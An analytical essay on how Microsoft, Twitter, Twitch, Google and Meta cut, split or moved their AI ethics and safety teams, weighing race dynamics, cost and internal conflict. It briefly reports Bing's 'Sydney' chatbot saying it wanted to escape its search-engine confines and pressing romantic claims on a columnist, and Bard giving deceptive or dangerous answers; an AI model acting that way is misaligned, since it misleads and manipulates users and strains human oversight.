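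By 2026 Microsoft had assigned the old team's main tasks to other staff, at least formally. Policy staff, engineers and researchers jointly write the guidance that turns rules into instructions for developers, and responsible AI "champions" in the product groups help to apply it. Every generative AI product must start with an assessment of its possible harms. From its 2024 report onwards, Microsoft has also described tests of high-risk products by experts independent of the product team, which partly answers the objection that embedded reviewers depend on the manager whose launch they might delay.

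Although all of this comes from Microsoft's own publications, it counts against the claim that the company gave up on responsible AI when it closed the team. But Microsoft formalised its specific requirements for generative AI only in 2023, and employees said the closure left a gap in the design of AI products while Microsoft was releasing them quickly.

### Bing chat

Microsoft presented its AI-powered Bing on 7 February 2023, a month before the closure, and at first let only a limited number of people use the chatbot. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine and declared its love for him. It also claimed that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) reported.

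*Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the two companies hurried to reassure the public. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, because the unnerving interactions mostly happened in long ones.

Microsoft argued that it could discover such problems only by releasing the product. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that month, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The argument has some merit, since a small preview did expose the fault, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot before most people could use it.

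The defence is weaker because Microsoft apparently had warning of the behaviour. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a public test in November 2022 that had already produced similar complaints. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of basing the chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, which draws on the same report, adds that OpenAI mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" answers.

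The March closure can't have caused any of this, because it came a month after the launch. The October reorganisation could have contributed, because it took most of the remaining specialists off the team four months before the launch, while they were working on the risks of OpenAI's technology. A larger team might have noticed the problem with long conversations and suggested a limit from the start.

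That is possible, but I doubt it would have changed much. Microsoft's readiness to launch despite warnings explains the episode better than a shortage of ethicists. Microsoft already had complaints from users and, reportedly, a warning from the company that built the model. The ethics team could only have added advice, and its advice on Image Creator hadn't stopped that launch. Platformer doesn't report that the team gave any advice on Bing chat.

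### The test in India

In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". More than a year later, Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that a 2022 test there had included an early version of GPT-4, before the review that was supposed to come first.

That review was the job of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that checks new models for major risks before release. Microsoft has written that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4, among other models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose that he had heard Microsoft began the test without the board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

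Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he reversed himself and said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

A syndicated copy of the article in the NZ Herald still contains the old denial. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, wrongly says that Microsoft confirmed the test only after a New Yorker investigation published in 2026. Roose's updated article included the confirmation in 2024.

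According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, reportedly heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. These claims are second-hand, but Microsoft has confirmed that the test took place without prior review.

The closure of the ethics team can't explain the Indian test either, since the test took place in 2022, before the team closed. The October reorganisation is an unlikely cause, even if the test came after it, because approving new models was the joint board's job and, in the published accounts, the ethics team has no part in that process. Microsoft ran the test without using the board's formal approval process.

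More plausibly, the same pressure led to both decisions. If leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands as fast as Montgomery said, that would explain why Microsoft broke up a team of advisers and why someone started a test before the safety board had seen it. Keeping the team would then have done little to prevent the test, because everyone else would have been under the same pressure.

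## Twitter and Twitch: ethics teams cut for cost or by a new owner, 2022 and 2023

Twitter and Twitch cut their AI ethics teams within five months of each other, when neither company was building a frontier model. They are useful comparisons with Microsoft because a rush to release such a model can't explain either cut.

### The cropping audit

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta), which audited Twitter's algorithms for unintended harms and biases. According to Gizmodo (2022), Twitter set up the team in 2021 and sought out engineers and researchers who openly criticised big technology companies.

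The team's best-known audit examined how Twitter cropped photographs. Since 2018 the company had used an algorithm to crop pictures in the timeline to a consistent size. The algorithm, trained on records of where people look in pictures, scored each part of a new picture for how eye-catching it was and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which it kept a lighter-skinned person and cropped out a darker-skinned one.

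That October, Twitter said in a blog post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, that its own tests hadn't shown racial or gender bias. It admitted that automatic cropping could still do harm and promised to rely on it less.

Those tests used only 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) used 10,000 for each pair, which reduced the margin to one point. Yee and Tantipongpipat worked on Twitter's ethics team, and Mishra worked on another research team there. For each comparison, they placed a randomly chosen celebrity photograph from one group beside one from another and recorded which person the algorithm scored higher. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means that the algorithm should choose each group about half the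 time.

It didn't. The first four results below come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) and the last from the paper.

| Groups compared | How often the algorithm chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

A test with 200 comparisons could easily have missed every gap in the table except the last. Twitter may also have used different photographs in its first test, but the sample size alone could explain why it found no gap.

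The cause of the racial gap is less clear. When the researchers scored each photograph separately, the preference for women remained, but among men the algorithm now favoured Black faces. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more once the researchers joined two pictures. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative. They also looked into complaints that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and those usually landed on details such as the number on a sports shirt.

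Twitter could have tried to even out the scores. Yee and colleagues thought this wouldn't be enough, because an algorithm can't determine what a crop will mean to the people who see it. Always choosing the highest score also turns a tiny difference in scores into the same crop every time someone posts the picture. They recommended giving users control. Twitter began testing full-size display of standard photographs in March 2021 and extended it to everyone in May.

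Gizmodo credits the team's findings with this change, but the order of events suggests the team deserves only part of the credit. Twitter promised to cut back on automatic cropping in October 2020, after the public complaints, and was testing the replacement two months before it published the audit. The findings may have influenced the design before they were published.

The team's clearer contribution was a reliable measurement and the code needed to repeat it. The team also ran a contest for outsiders to find bias in the algorithm. Sasha Costanza-Chock, whose work on design the audit cites, welcomed this openness but said companies also need internal "bias and harms teams", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

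Publication also let others check Twitter's own account. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a separate study of cropping systems, reports that Twitter had described the algorithm's training data in two ways. One description listed three public datasets, and the other mentioned additional data from third parties.

### Musk's layoffs

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. Chowdhury's team had already paused some of its work because of the sale and had been told to keep a low profile, according to a summary of a Wired report by the news site ForkLog. On the evening of 3 November, the company began its mass layoffs with the ethics team.

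Kristian Lum, one of its researchers, wrote that Twitter had let go of the entire team "minus one". AdExchanger, citing CNBC, reports that the team shrank from 17 people to one. Some accounts, such as The Quint's list of affected teams, say that Twitter cut the whole team.

Twitter gave reasons only for the layoffs as a whole. In an email signed "Twitter", it told staff that the cuts would put the company "on a healthy path". Musk wrote on 4 November that he had no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter cut about 3,700 of its roughly 7,500 employees. Musk reportedly also wanted to save up to $1 billion a year on infrastructure.

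Twitter needed to save money, but that doesn't explain why the ethics team lost 94% of its staff when the company as a whole lost about half. Even at a generous $500,000 per person, the 16 jobs would have cost $8 million a year, as much as Twitter was losing every two days. Twitter also closed its human rights team, which worked to protect people at risk in conflicts such as the one in Ethiopia. By contrast, it reportedly laid off only 15% of its trust and safety department at first.

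Twitter's need for savings explains the size of the layoffs, but the new owner's priorities better explain which teams disappeared. An owner who wants to halve a workforce within days may close small teams because they bring in no revenue, and he may also dislike their work. Chowdhury told Wired, in remarks republished by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that she believed people misread ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda". Her team had been studying political bias, and former employees told Wired that the team's findings could have helped platforms avoid penalising some viewpoints unfairly.

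That is Chowdhury's view of how others saw her work, and neither the email nor Musk's post mentions the team. The Twitter case has no evidence comparable to the Microsoft recording. But even before Musk took over, the staff expected him to close the team, which makes a last-minute decision based purely on the company's finances less likely.

### Twitch

Amazon, which owns Twitch, announced 9,000 layoffs on 20 March 2023, on top of 18,000 it had already confirmed. The same day, Twitch's new chief executive, Clancy (2023), announced in *An update about our workforce* that just over 400 people would lose their jobs. He blamed the economy, said that user and revenue growth had "not kept pace with our expectations", and didn't mention AI.

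Liao reported in *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls* that Twitch had cut staff in marketing, customer support, original programming, trust and safety, and Responsible AI. Staff had to wait until Friday to find out who would be laid off. One laid-off employee couldn't see "any rhyme or reason" in some of the choices. Another thought Twitch had hired for growth that came from outside events such as the pandemic. An advertising agent who worked with the platform told Liao that Twitch had long been bloated.

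Former employees told Bloomberg Law that Twitch had cut about 15% of the staff who monitored abusive or illegal behaviour and closed a new team that monitored the ethics of its AI work (*Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers*, 2023). They spoke anonymously to protect their job prospects. AdExchanger reports that Twitch cut 50 monitoring jobs. If both figures describe the same cut, Twitch had about 330 monitoring staff beforehand.

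Twitch declined to comment to the Financial Times about the ethics team, and no published account explains who would check whether the product teams took over the ethics team's work on bias.

Cost explains the layoffs at Twitch better than those at Twitter. Liao reports that Twitch laid off about 15% of the company and the same share of its monitoring staff. The company-wide figure may be too low. D'Anastasio (2024), in *Amazon set to lay off 35% of its staff at streaming platform*, reported that Twitch was about to cut another 500 jobs the following January, which implies that only about 1,400 people then worked there. If the March layoffs took more than 15% of the company, the monitoring staff were cut slightly less than average. D'Anastasio also notes that Twitch was still unprofitable nine years after Amazon bought it.

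Twitch closed its ethics team altogether, so the team fared worse than average. Managers may not have valued it, but a new team is also easy to cut because few people inside the company rely on it yet and closing it doesn't affect older operations. None of the published reports gives the team's size or describes a dispute between it and management.

Twitch later ended the contracts of its Safety Advisory Council, according to Nieman Lab. Esports News UK's *Amazon Layoffs affect Twitch employees, including Trust and Safety Team* describes further layoffs in October 2025, though it relies at least partly on a social media post. Repeated cuts over more than two years look more like an ongoing effort to save money than a single decision against AI ethics.

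### Lost audits and lost moderators

The most direct loss at Twitter was the research. Joan Deitchman, a former senior manager on the team, said it had worked on how algorithms amplify posts, on giving users a choice of algorithm, and on tools for ethical AI. In 2021 Twitter had promised to publish more studies like the cropping audit. One remaining employee could hardly have kept up that work, and Twitter didn't answer when Gizmodo asked whether any of it would continue.

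It is much harder to show that users suffered as a result, because a bias that nobody measures leaves no record. Before the 10,000-comparison test, Twitter could honestly say it had found no racial bias in its cropping, and without an audit team it could have gone on saying so. Most of the reporting on the closure also appeared within days or months, too early to identify problems the team might have caught later.

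Outsiders can do some of this work. Users spotted the cropping problem first, and one of them ran a test with 92 comparisons. But a test of that size has a margin of error of about ten points, more than twice the overall racial gap that Twitter eventually measured. A larger audit usually needs code or data from the company, and most of the people who had prepared such releases at Twitter no longer worked there.

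KQED reported a 500% surge in the use of a racist slur on Twitter and attributed it to trolls emboldened by Musk's purchase. The loss of the ethics team is an unlikely cause, because the team neither wrote the rules on posts nor removed posts. The team did study which posts the algorithms spread, so its absence might have mattered indirectly, but nobody has measured such an effect.

The loss of moderators is a more plausible cause of lasting problems with abuse. Twitter initially cut trust and safety by 15%, but further cuts followed, and by January 2023 Fortune (2023) described the department as "radically diminished". That month Twitter cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including its head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. It also eliminated jobs on the teams handling misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Amnesty International USA (2022) criticised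 the closure of the ethics and human rights teams but noted that Twitter had consistently failed to deal with abuse even before Musk arrived.

At Twitch, too, the former employees' worries about abuse are mainly about the loss of people who monitored streams, not the AI ethics team. That team was new and has no known published audit, so there is no earlier record to compare with what happened after it was cut.

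A publication that comes out after layoffs can also wrongly suggest that work continued. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Twitch* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and colleagues, 2023), which summarizes a study by the consultancy BSR, was published three and a half weeks after the Twitch layoffs. BSR and Twitch had finished the assessment by mid-2022, so it doesn't show how much of this work Twitch could still do after the cuts.

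### Cuts without a model race

Andrew Strait, a former DeepMind ethics researcher, told the Financial Times in March 2023 that companies were neglecting responsible AI because of competition and the push to market. The newspaper included Twitter and Twitch in its survey, but his explanation fits neither well. Twitter was losing money and had a new owner, and Twitch was an unprofitable subsidiary going through layoffs. Each had enough reason to cut a small team without any pressure to release a frontier model.

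Ordinary commercial competition could still have played a part. Both companies needed more revenue, and Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, warned in the same article that closing these teams would leave algorithms at the mercy of "advertising imperatives". Amazon also had AI ambitions, but the savings from cutting Twitch's ethics team would have made no noticeable difference to them.

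Twitter and Twitch cut their ethics teams without being in the AI race, so a closure at a company in the race isn't enough to blame the race. At Microsoft, the argument for blaming it depends on a recording of what John Montgomery told his staff about speed. Without that recording, the closure would look much more like Twitch's.

Musk entered the AI race after Twitter's ethics team had been cut. According to Bove, he was reportedly recruiting people by March 2023 to build a Twitter rival to ChatGPT. That same month, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Later that year he founded xAI, a frontier lab whose safety reporting has since drawn criticism. Competition gave Musk no evident reason to rebuild an ethics team at Twitter, though it hadn't caused the cuts.

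## Google: from the Gebru dispute to the move of DeepMind's responsibility team, 2020 to 2026

Google's disputes with its ethics staff began before the race to release chatbots. The two leaders of its Ethical AI team left on bitter terms in December 2020 and February 2021, when neither Google nor OpenAI had a chatbot on the market. By early 2023 Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, and in 2026 it was behind again. This makes it possible to compare how Google treated ethics work with and without a rival pulling ahead.

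### Gebru, Mitchell and the paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial face-analysis systems misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

In 2020 the two wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviews the risks of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Training them takes a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit from the models. Text from the web also over-represents some groups. OpenAI gathered the training data for its GPT-2 model by following links posted on Reddit, where 67% of American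 users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The "parrot" of the title is a model that strings words together without understanding them, although readers find meaning in the result. The paper recommends that developers document their data, weigh the costs before they build, and put more research into approaches that don't depend on model size.

None of this called for Google to withdraw a product. But the company had a commercial interest in the subject, because it had used BERT, one of its own language models, in its search engine since 2019.

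Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks. Reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Colleagues of Gebru answered that Google often cleared papers at short notice and that its reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not for omitted research. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and counted 128 references.

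Dean had a point about energy. In 2021, he and other researchers calculated that a widely cited estimate, which the paper used, had overstated the emissions of one Google experiment by a factor of 88. A revision can usually fix such a fault, but Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if managers met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected and what they had said. Otherwise, she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. She also wrote to an internal group for women in AI research, criticising how Google treated minority staff. On 2 December the company told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her message to the group as a reason for not waiting.

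Gebru said Google had fired her, and Dean maintained that she had resigned. The two sides largely agree that she had offered to leave on certain conditions and at a later date, and that Google ended her employment at once. "Resigned" is therefore misleading, even if "fired" leaves out her ultimatum. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Nobody disputes that Google fired Mitchell. After Gebru left, Mitchell used a program to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated her colleague. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Her supporters saw the dismissal as retaliation. Google's stated reason may well be true, since many employers would dismiss someone for copying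 such files, but she would have had no reason to search her email without the quarrel over Gebru.

Conflict with management explains both departures better than anything else. The dispute was on record before either woman left, and Google expanded its responsible AI research afterwards, which it would not have done if it had been trying to save money or get rid of the function. It put Marian Croak, a senior engineer, in charge of the research that February, and in May she announced plans to double the research staff to 200.

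A race to release chatbots is a poor explanation for the exits, because ChatGPT was almost two years away and Google was keeping its own conversational model, LaMDA, from the public. Broader commercial interests may have mattered, since a company can want gentler papers about its technology even without a close competitor. Reuters reported that December that Google had added an extra review for research on "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in at least one paper.

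### Bard and the risk review

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders were still defending caution. CNBC reported that Dean told staff the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation. But Google also feared for its search business and declared a "code red" that winter (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

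In January 2023, The New York Times reported that an internal Google presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI products. The presentation also set out a "Green Lane" intended to speed up approval by the staff who checked whether the technology was fair and ethical.

Google announced Bard, its chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its AI-powered Bing. Dean's worry about reputation proved reasonable when an example in Bard's publicity contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

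Bloomberg reported on 19 April 2023 that one employee who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice could kill. In February an employee wrote on an internal message board that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Current and former employees also told Bloomberg that managers had instructed ethics staff not to get in the way of the generative AI tools under development.

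In the formal review, members of the Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against Google's AI principles, concluded that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, the team's director, overruled them. The New York Times had reported earlier in April that she altered their document, removing the recommendation against release and playing down the dangers.

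Gennai denied watering anything down. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and warnings to users. Google opened Bard to a limited number of people in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

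Her account and the reviewers' account are compatible on the central fact that the reviewers' objection to the launch didn't reach the final decision as they had written it. Whether that was improper depends on the reviewers' role. If their role was only to list risks, Gennai kept them within it, but then Google's best-known ethics review had no way to recommend against the company's most important launch in years.

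Bard's launch is the strongest evidence of race dynamics at Google. Within about three months of a named rival's success, Google went from holding back its chatbot to releasing one over its own reviewers' objections. The presentation about accepting more risk came in between, so timing isn't the only evidence. The release was small and labelled as experimental, which limited the danger, and Google could learn from it as Microsoft hoped to learn from Bing. These points help justify how Google launched Bard, but they don't explain why it launched when it did.

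Competition reduced the influence of the team that reviewed Bard, and cost-cutting had little to do with it. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, roughly 6% of its workforce, and Bloomberg counted at least three responsible AI staff among those laid off, but the team still existed afterwards.

The day after Bloomberg's report, Google announced that it was merging Google Brain, its main AI research group in California, with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, the head of the merged lab, told staff in a note published by Google DeepMind (2023) that the lab needed to "work with greater speed" and promised to do so "safely and responsibly".

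### Splitting the reviewers, then moving them closer

Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team, known inside the company as RESIN, in January 2024. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the team had stopped the release of AI image generators and of voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. But while every project had to go through a privacy review, most product teams didn't have to consult RESIN, so it had no say over projects they didn't bring to it.

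Gennai stepped down as the team's leader around the time of the split. Google kept reviewing projects against its principles, but it split up the reviewers and moved much of the team to trust and safety.

RESIN had already been moved in 2022, when it joined the compliance unit of Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Google said this would bring "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", but some members worried about how the move would change their work. Bard's reviewers were therefore part of global affairs when Gennai overruled them. In 2026, Google moved a much larger group into the same division.

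In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the company was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was spending more on testing AI. Pichai also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more "red teaming", in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. He said the changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what.

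This is the usual argument for embedding ethics staff, and it was somewhat persuasive after Bard. But Pichai said the purpose of the whole reorganisation was to "improve velocity and execution". He hoped the same structure would make Google both faster and more careful.

There is little evidence of why Google split RESIN. Google was certainly racing in January 2024, but no document or recording comparable to the Microsoft one links the split to a release date, and a reorganisation is as plausible a cause as a wish for less resistance. The best argument for suspicion is that RESIN had blocked products, and splitting it removed one of the few groups at Google known to have done so. The best counterargument is that a voluntary review was a poor design and that Google was replacing it with requirements for every launch.

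In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini image generator from making images of people after it produced historically absurd pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. The scandal is poor evidence about RESIN's break-up, because the feature came out within weeks of it and most of the work must have happened before. The scandal led Hassabis to demand more control, which he got, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*.

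### The weapons pledge and Brin's memo

Google next changed the AI principles that its ethics staff apply. It had published them in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles included a list of things the company would not build, including AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the decision in a company blog post, writing that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer excludes any category of product outright.

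In this case, unusually, Google itself gave competition as a reason. Hassabis and Manyika were writing about rivalry between countries, not Google's rivalry with OpenAI, but the two overlap in the market for government contracts. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier, and in November 2024 Meta and Anthropic had both arranged for American defence agencies to use their models. If Google had kept its pledge, it would have left those agencies' business to its competitors.

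Politics may also have contributed. Google changed the principles 15 days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when American technology companies were revising several policies that his supporters disliked. The change had nothing to do with cost or with moving staff into product teams. It made weapons projects harder for reviewers to oppose, because they can no longer cite a published ban and have to argue that a particular project fails a general test.

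Later that month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the employees working on Gemini that competition "has accelerated immensely and the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", in a memo that the New York Times obtained. He recommended working 60 hours a week, which he called the "sweet spot of productivity", and coming to the office at least every weekday. In a passage published by The Verge, he also complained that Google couldn't keep building "nanny products" that were "overrun with filters".

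Brin's complaint could refer to filters that make a product worse by refusing harmless requests, which can be removed without reducing safety, or to filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. He didn't distinguish between them in the published passages, so a product manager who wanted to drop either kind could have quoted him. The memo clearly shows that one of Google's most powerful people thought the company was in a race, but it doesn't mention cutting a safety team, so it can't explain any particular cut.

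A year and a half later, a DeepMind engineer told Nolan that they had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race", and that people were burning out.

The changed principles took practical effect in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter opposing the agreement. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. As in the models of a race, the only company to show restraint suffered for it, but the harm came from a customer rather than from a rival's head start.

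Some of DeepMind's safety staff left because of the agreement. Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years on its AI safety team. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a first-hand account of a campaign against the deal, describes trying to get the lab to make "AI ethics commitments" that would "hold under pressure". Turner wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

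More researchers left in the autumn. Andreas Kirsch resigned in early October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left shortly afterwards. They argue that once a model runs on a classified network, Google can see little of what the military does with it and has no clear power to stop a particular use. Google has said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles. That review is a weaker check than it would have been before February 2025, because the principles no longer forbid weapons.

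These departures are more like Gebru's than like a layoff, because people left after objecting to a decision and failing to change it. Unlike in Gebru's case, Google made this decision partly to compete, according to its own account of the change in its principles.

### Moving 90 people to global affairs

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal email and message-board discussions, that Google would transfer DeepMind's AI responsibility team to the global affairs division. The team had about 90 people. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the report, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, its work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The team therefore did both safety and ethics work. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation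 in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

Some members feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work. Testers who don't know what a new model can do, or how its developers trained it, may not know which dangers to look for. These members also worried about the independence of their research in a division whose job is to represent Google to governments. Some therefore asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

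Helen King, who heads the team, assured staff that it would keep its headcount and its computing power, which it needs in large amounts to test frontier models. A company spokesperson said that many teams at Google worked on AI safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

Pichai had used almost the same word in 2024 to justify the opposite move, which was meant to bring responsibility staff closer to the models. The 2026 move is meant to bring them closer to each other. Both aims are defensible, but Google hasn't explained publicly why closeness to the models mattered less after two years. A plausible reason is duplication, since by 2026 Google had responsibility staff in several divisions.

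There is also a case for moving testers out of the lab they test. In global affairs, the team no longer depends on the head of Gemini for promotions and budgets. Working near the compliance staff might give the team more authority, because company lawyers can sometimes force changes that ethics staff can't.

RESIN's history counts against that hope. RESIN was in global affairs when it reviewed Bard, and its objections didn't stop the launch. Lobbyists also have an interest in what testers publish, because a finding that Gemini helps people make weapons could be awkward during negotiations over a new law. The move has replaced one conflict of interest with another and put the responsibility team further from the information it needs.

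King co-chaired DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates the lab's research and projects, with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The reports on the transfer don't discuss the council, but a great deal depends on whether King keeps her seat. If she does, her team will still have direct access to the people who approve projects. A promise about headcount and computing power won't make up for the loss of that seat.

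### A company trying to catch up

Google told staff about the transfer within weeks of a change in DeepMind's leadership. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Dean left to start a company.

Google was struggling with its models at the time. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, then missed that date and another in July. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead. In a single week in June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, and OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders.

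In his half of *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, an announcement written with Hassabis, Pichai said, "We have to accelerate all this work." According to Insider.gr's *Google*, the Financial Times interpreted the changes as a shift from London's culture of scientific research to a product business that could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff also told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google and that power was moving to California. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

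The evidence that the race also caused the transfer of the responsibility team is circumstantial. Google had just fallen behind, and testers are among the people who might hold up a release. But neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the team in their messages of 5 August, and nobody has published a recording like the Microsoft one, or any remark by a Google executive, that connects the transfer to speed.

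Cost is an even weaker explanation if King's assurance holds, because a transfer that keeps every job and all the computing power saves almost nothing. Google also cannot say that it is embedding the work in product teams, since it has done the reverse. Conflict may have contributed, as DeepMind saw petitions and a union drive that year, but no report links this team to those disputes. The remaining explanation is the wider reorganisation, in which Google brought DeepMind's functions under the parent company's control. The race was a main cause of that reorganisation, so it probably contributed indirectly to the transfer.

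### Since the transfer

Google left some safety work at DeepMind. In mid-September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on artificial general intelligence. One of the first is by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, whom Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* describes as safety researchers at DeepMind. They discuss how to keep a model's reasoning readable so that people can check it step by step. They propose, among other measures, limiting how much computation a model can do in sequence without leaving a legible trace.

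Researchers who study how to control advanced models still work beside the people who build them, while many of those who test for misuse and effects on users have moved elsewhere. This division fits the race argument, but it could equally reflect an ordinary distinction between research and evaluation.

In his own essay for the institute, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models to it up to 30 days before release, and passing its tests could later become compulsory. He also allowed for a coordinated slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Outside testing would make it less important where Google puts its own testers, because others could find what they missed or weren't free to publish.

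No public information yet shows whether the transferred team has kept its access to Gemini's developers. The best evidence would be the quality of its tests, especially whether they start before a model is finished and whether a bad result ever delays a release. A late safety report would prove little by itself, because Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, when the team was still part of DeepMind.

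## Meta: dissolved teams and automated risk review, 2022 to 2026

Meta closed one ethics team in 2022 and split up another in 2023. From 2025 it also gave software much of the work of checking new products, which human reviewers had done. This change probably matters more than the loss of the two teams, because the reviewers could delay a launch, while the teams had little power.

### The Responsible Innovation team

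Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Its engineers, ethicists and civil rights specialists advised product teams on how new features could harm society. They advised on a proposal to let Facebook Dating users filter potential partners by race (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*), and Facebook left the filter out.

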